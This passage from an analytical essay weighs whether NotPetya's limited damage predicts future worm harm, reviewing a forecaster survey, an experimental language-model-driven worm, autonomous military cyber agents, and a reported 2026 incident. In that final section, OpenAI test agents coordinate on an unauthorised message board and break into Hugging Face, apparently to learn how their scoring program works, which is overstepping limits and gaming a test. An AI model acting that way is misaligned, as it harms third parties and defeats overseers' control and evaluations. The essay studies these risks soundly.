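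With only one case, the 25 percent depends mostly on the prior, so it is not a forecast. But the gap between the two results shows that most of the reassurance in the history of worms comes from worms that a believer in the no-aims explanation would exclude. Freitas-Groff concedes that forecasters can end up playing "reference-class tennis", each side choosing the class of events that suits it, but replies that one can at least see which class a high or low estimate depends on. Sandworm's other attacks add a little to the sample, but the same unit carried them out, and it mostly chose its victims one at a time.

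The last difficulty is that luck limited the damage. The power cut that saved a copy of Maersk's directory made little difference to the total damage. A more important piece of luck for the rest of the world was that the attackers started from one country's tax software and did not have the program search the internet for targets. But even a worst-case attack would probably have done little damage relative to world output, so it would not have vindicated the strong version unless power, telephones and banks had failed together.

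### How far one case should move a belief

A worked example can show how much depends on what the attackers wanted. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

One claim about why worms have stayed within limits is that attackers' aims were the limit, and a rival claim is that defence and recovery were. Someone might think the two equally likely before hearing of NotPetya. If defence and recovery were the limit, bounded damage was to be expected whatever the attackers wanted, so this example assumes a probability of 90 percent. If aims were the limit, the probability of bounded damage depends on how much harm the attackers were trying to do. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities.

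| What the attackers wanted | Chance of bounded damage if aims were the limit | Chance if defence and recovery were the limit | Resulting belief that aims were the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much harm as possible, anywhere | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Wide harm in Ukraine, without caring about the rest | 50% | 90% | 36% |
| A limited blow to Ukraine | 80% | 90% | 47% |

In the top row, the odds go from 1:1 to 20:90, and belief that aims were the limit falls from 50 percent to 18. In the bottom row, that belief barely changes, because bounded damage would be expected under both claims if the attacker wanted little. The middle row is closest to the evidence about the officers' intentions. In that row, someone who began 80 percent sure that aims were the limit would still be 69 percent sure.

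Allowing for luck also reduces the shift. If defence and recovery would have kept the damage bounded only 70 percent of the time, the middle row ends at 42 percent instead of 36.

So far the example uses only the fact that the damage was bounded. NotPetya also ranks among the costliest worms, which is evidence for the explanation from missing aims. Suppose a destructive worm would be twice as likely to rank that high if the explanation were true. Doubling the odds raises the middle row to 53 percent, slightly above where it started, and the top row to 31 percent.

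The attackers' aims and the victims' defences may both have affected the damage, although the example treats them as competing explanations. NotPetya's damage was bounded yet unusually large, which is hard to explain by either factor alone. It is unsurprising under the weak version of the explanation from missing aims, in which both factors mattered.

### Motive without skill

Another reason worms have done limited harm, according to Halstead and Righetti, is that the people who would release a very destructive one cannot build it. They think the hardest part is developing an "elite exploit", which works on more than ten million machines, needs no action by the user and gives the attacker extensive remote control. The American analysts who built EternalBlue reportedly needed almost a year. Brokers offer $1 million to $7 million for such an exploit, whereas a wiper or ransomware payload sells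 for about $1,000. The only two major worms since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, appeared within three months of such exploits being leaked.

NotPetya doesn't fit this argument well, because it entered companies through M.E.Doc and, at Merck, probably spread so fast because of stolen passwords. WannaCry fits better because it relied on the exploit to spread. Halstead and Righetti also acknowledge that the rest of the work cannot be easy. The leaked tools were available to everyone, and plenty of lone hackers would have liked to use them, but only two states produced worms that did great damage.

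They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people who have done very well in forecasting tournaments. They invited 33 people. Participants received a 16-page version of an early draft, without the authors' estimates, and were paid about $700 on average. In July and August 2025, 8 experts and 13 superforecasters took part. In a second wave that winter, 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts replied.

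The second wave covered willingness and ability. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker of a given type would release a data-damaging worm within a year if it could. Ability is the chance that a randomly chosen attacker of that type could develop an elite exploit with a year's work. Each cell gives the medians for the authors, the experts and the superforecasters, in that order.

| Type of attacker | Willing to release a worm | Able to develop the exploit |
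|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyist | 99%, 90%, 99% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Lone professional | 85%, 85%, 99% | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4%, 60%, 90% | 6%, 1%, 25% |
| State team of 100 | 4%, 57%, 18% | 33%, 27%, 70% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3%, 35%, 5% | 95%, 94%, 95% |

On these figures, lone hackers have the motive but not the skill, while the most capable states usually lack the motive. The no-aims explanation would then be roughly right about those states but wrong about everyone else. But part of this pattern comes from how the question was framed. With perhaps a million hobbyists and about five states in the top group, the chance of finding at least one willing attacker is bound to be higher among the hobbyists. Halstead and Righetti say they should perhaps have treated the number of attackers separately. They also moved some of their own estimates of ability towards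 the survey's, so the agreement between the two on ability is not independent.

Participants in the first wave considered a scenario in which free-to-download AI models without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. The median expert's probability of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026 rose by a factor of about 3.5, to 41 percent. The median superforecaster's tripled, to 15 percent. Expected damage from all such worms that year rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion among experts, and from $10 billion to $33 billion among superforecasters.

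The increases are more informative than the totals. Halstead and Righetti find even the starting figures implausible, because past worms of this kind have cost about $1 billion a year on average. Their sample of experts was also very small and chosen partly for being easy to reach, and some of the experts had commented on drafts of the study.

The median superforecaster expected AI to reach this level in 2029 or 2030, and the median expert in 2031 or 2032 (Halstead and Righetti give two dates for each group). In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which wrote working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times. An earlier Claude model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now call the survey's dates conservative and cannot rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos would meet their standard.

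Halstead and Righetti's work suggests that the rarity of such worms is no guide to the future if AI gives the necessary skill to people who want to cause havoc everywhere. But they still use NotPetya and WannaCry to judge how bad a single worm could be. In their model, AI makes an attack more likely but does not change the damage per attack. Their figures also exclude worms that can rewrite themselves after release, which are the systems that people who fear self-copying AI mainly have in mind.

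Defenders can use the same AI models to find and repair flaws. Halstead and Righetti expect a more capable model to raise the risk for two weeks to three months, while users are still installing patches. They are unsure about the longer term, when developers could fix many flaws before releasing their software.

### A worm that devises its own attacks

Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, built the kind of worm that Halstead and Righetti left out. It runs its language model on machines it has already taken over, so the attacker pays nothing for each new infection. Anyone can download the model, so no AI company can cut off the worm's access to it.

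*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the tests. The researchers released the worm 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 varied machines. On average, it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. It also used public security notices to exploit three flaws disclosed after its language model was trained.

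Victims of WannaCry and NotPetya had had months to install a patch, as one reader pointed out when the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) discussed another worm on his blog. A worm that can exploit newly announced flaws would leave defenders much less time, which weakens any inference from NotPetya that relies on patches.

Other inferences still hold. The researchers made their test network deliberately vulnerable and did not try to make the worm hard to detect. Dividing a network, cancelling stolen logins and isolating infected machines would still interrupt the worm's spread, and these precautions would have helped Maersk most. The worm was also slow, taking a week to reach about 20 machines. NotPetya infected all 50 machines in a laboratory test in under half an hour, though every one had a flaw it could exploit. Merck did not have time to disconnect its offices, but a company facing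 a worm about as slow as the adaptive one would. Faster models and hardware could shorten that time.

The worm in the experiment could adapt, but the researchers had built it to spread, not to destroy anything. NotPetya's makers had a destructive aim, but their worm could not adapt, so neither case shows what an adaptive worm built to destroy would do.

### Weapons with a destructive aim

States might produce that combination deliberately. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe weapons that would plan and carry out whole hacking operations by themselves. They consider such weapons a credible route to catastrophe, by which they mean losses at least as large as those from the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

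Dubber and Lazar argue that a criminal wants money, but a state that builds such a weapon wants to threaten its rivals, so it will probably design the weapon to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies. A small state might also want one that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government. They also argue that states could lose control of these agents, because software that goes wrong can copy itself and keep running, while an autonomous tank would soon run out of fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar expect states to deploy the agents as soon as they can, even before testing them fully.

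If Dubber and Lazar are right, NotPetya is a poor guide to the harm such a weapon could do. Most of its victims could rebuild because the power stayed on and suppliers abroad were still working, but this weapon would attack those services. However, even Sandworm's carefully prepared attacks on the Ukrainian grid cut the power for only a few hours. Dubber and Lazar also assume that a state would accept a weapon it might lose control of, although a state that wants to make threats needs to be able to call the attack off.

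Their case rests on incentives and capabilities rather than on an actual incident. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous weapon of this kind. They thought AI tools could already handle most stages of an attack almost unaided, but were weakest at deciding independently what to do inside the target.

### Agents that pursued a goal together

A year later, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the incident. They found that the agents had coordinated the break-in over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised (*Brief independent investigation of agents'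 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the main figures. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the program that scored their test worked.

OpenAI was running these agents, and they did not spread by copying themselves from one victim to the next, so they were not a worm. But they pursued a goal, shared what they had learned and divided up the work, none of which NotPetya could do. NotPetya's copies never communicated, so a copy that failed on one network was no help to a copy on another. NotPetya is therefore weaker evidence about how an outbreak of agents like these would run out of places to spread.

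The incident fits the weak version of the no-aims explanation. The agents wanted information about a test, and wiping Hugging Face's computers would not have helped them get it. Their narrow goal limited the harm they had reason to do, much as the officers' focus on Ukraine limited the harm from NotPetya. For the same reason, the break-in does not test how well defences would hold against agents that wanted to destroy as much as possible.

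The evidence about the agents' motives has weaknesses. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* explains that almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. When the report appeared on LessWrong, a commenter objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95 percent of the activity, and that they had analysed the transcripts with a model that had taken part in it. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had let the investigators come back twice for more information.

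Some people see the incident as a useful warning. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares it to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. That accident led to the first computer emergency response team, and similar teams later formed around the world. If defences improve after each scare, the damage from the next attack may stay limited even when the attacker's aims are worse.

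But the improvement was slow. The first team began with four part-time workers, and the international network was not really in place until about 2005. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that defenders will have that long to prepare for groups of agents built to attack. Whoever builds these groups will not publish how they work.
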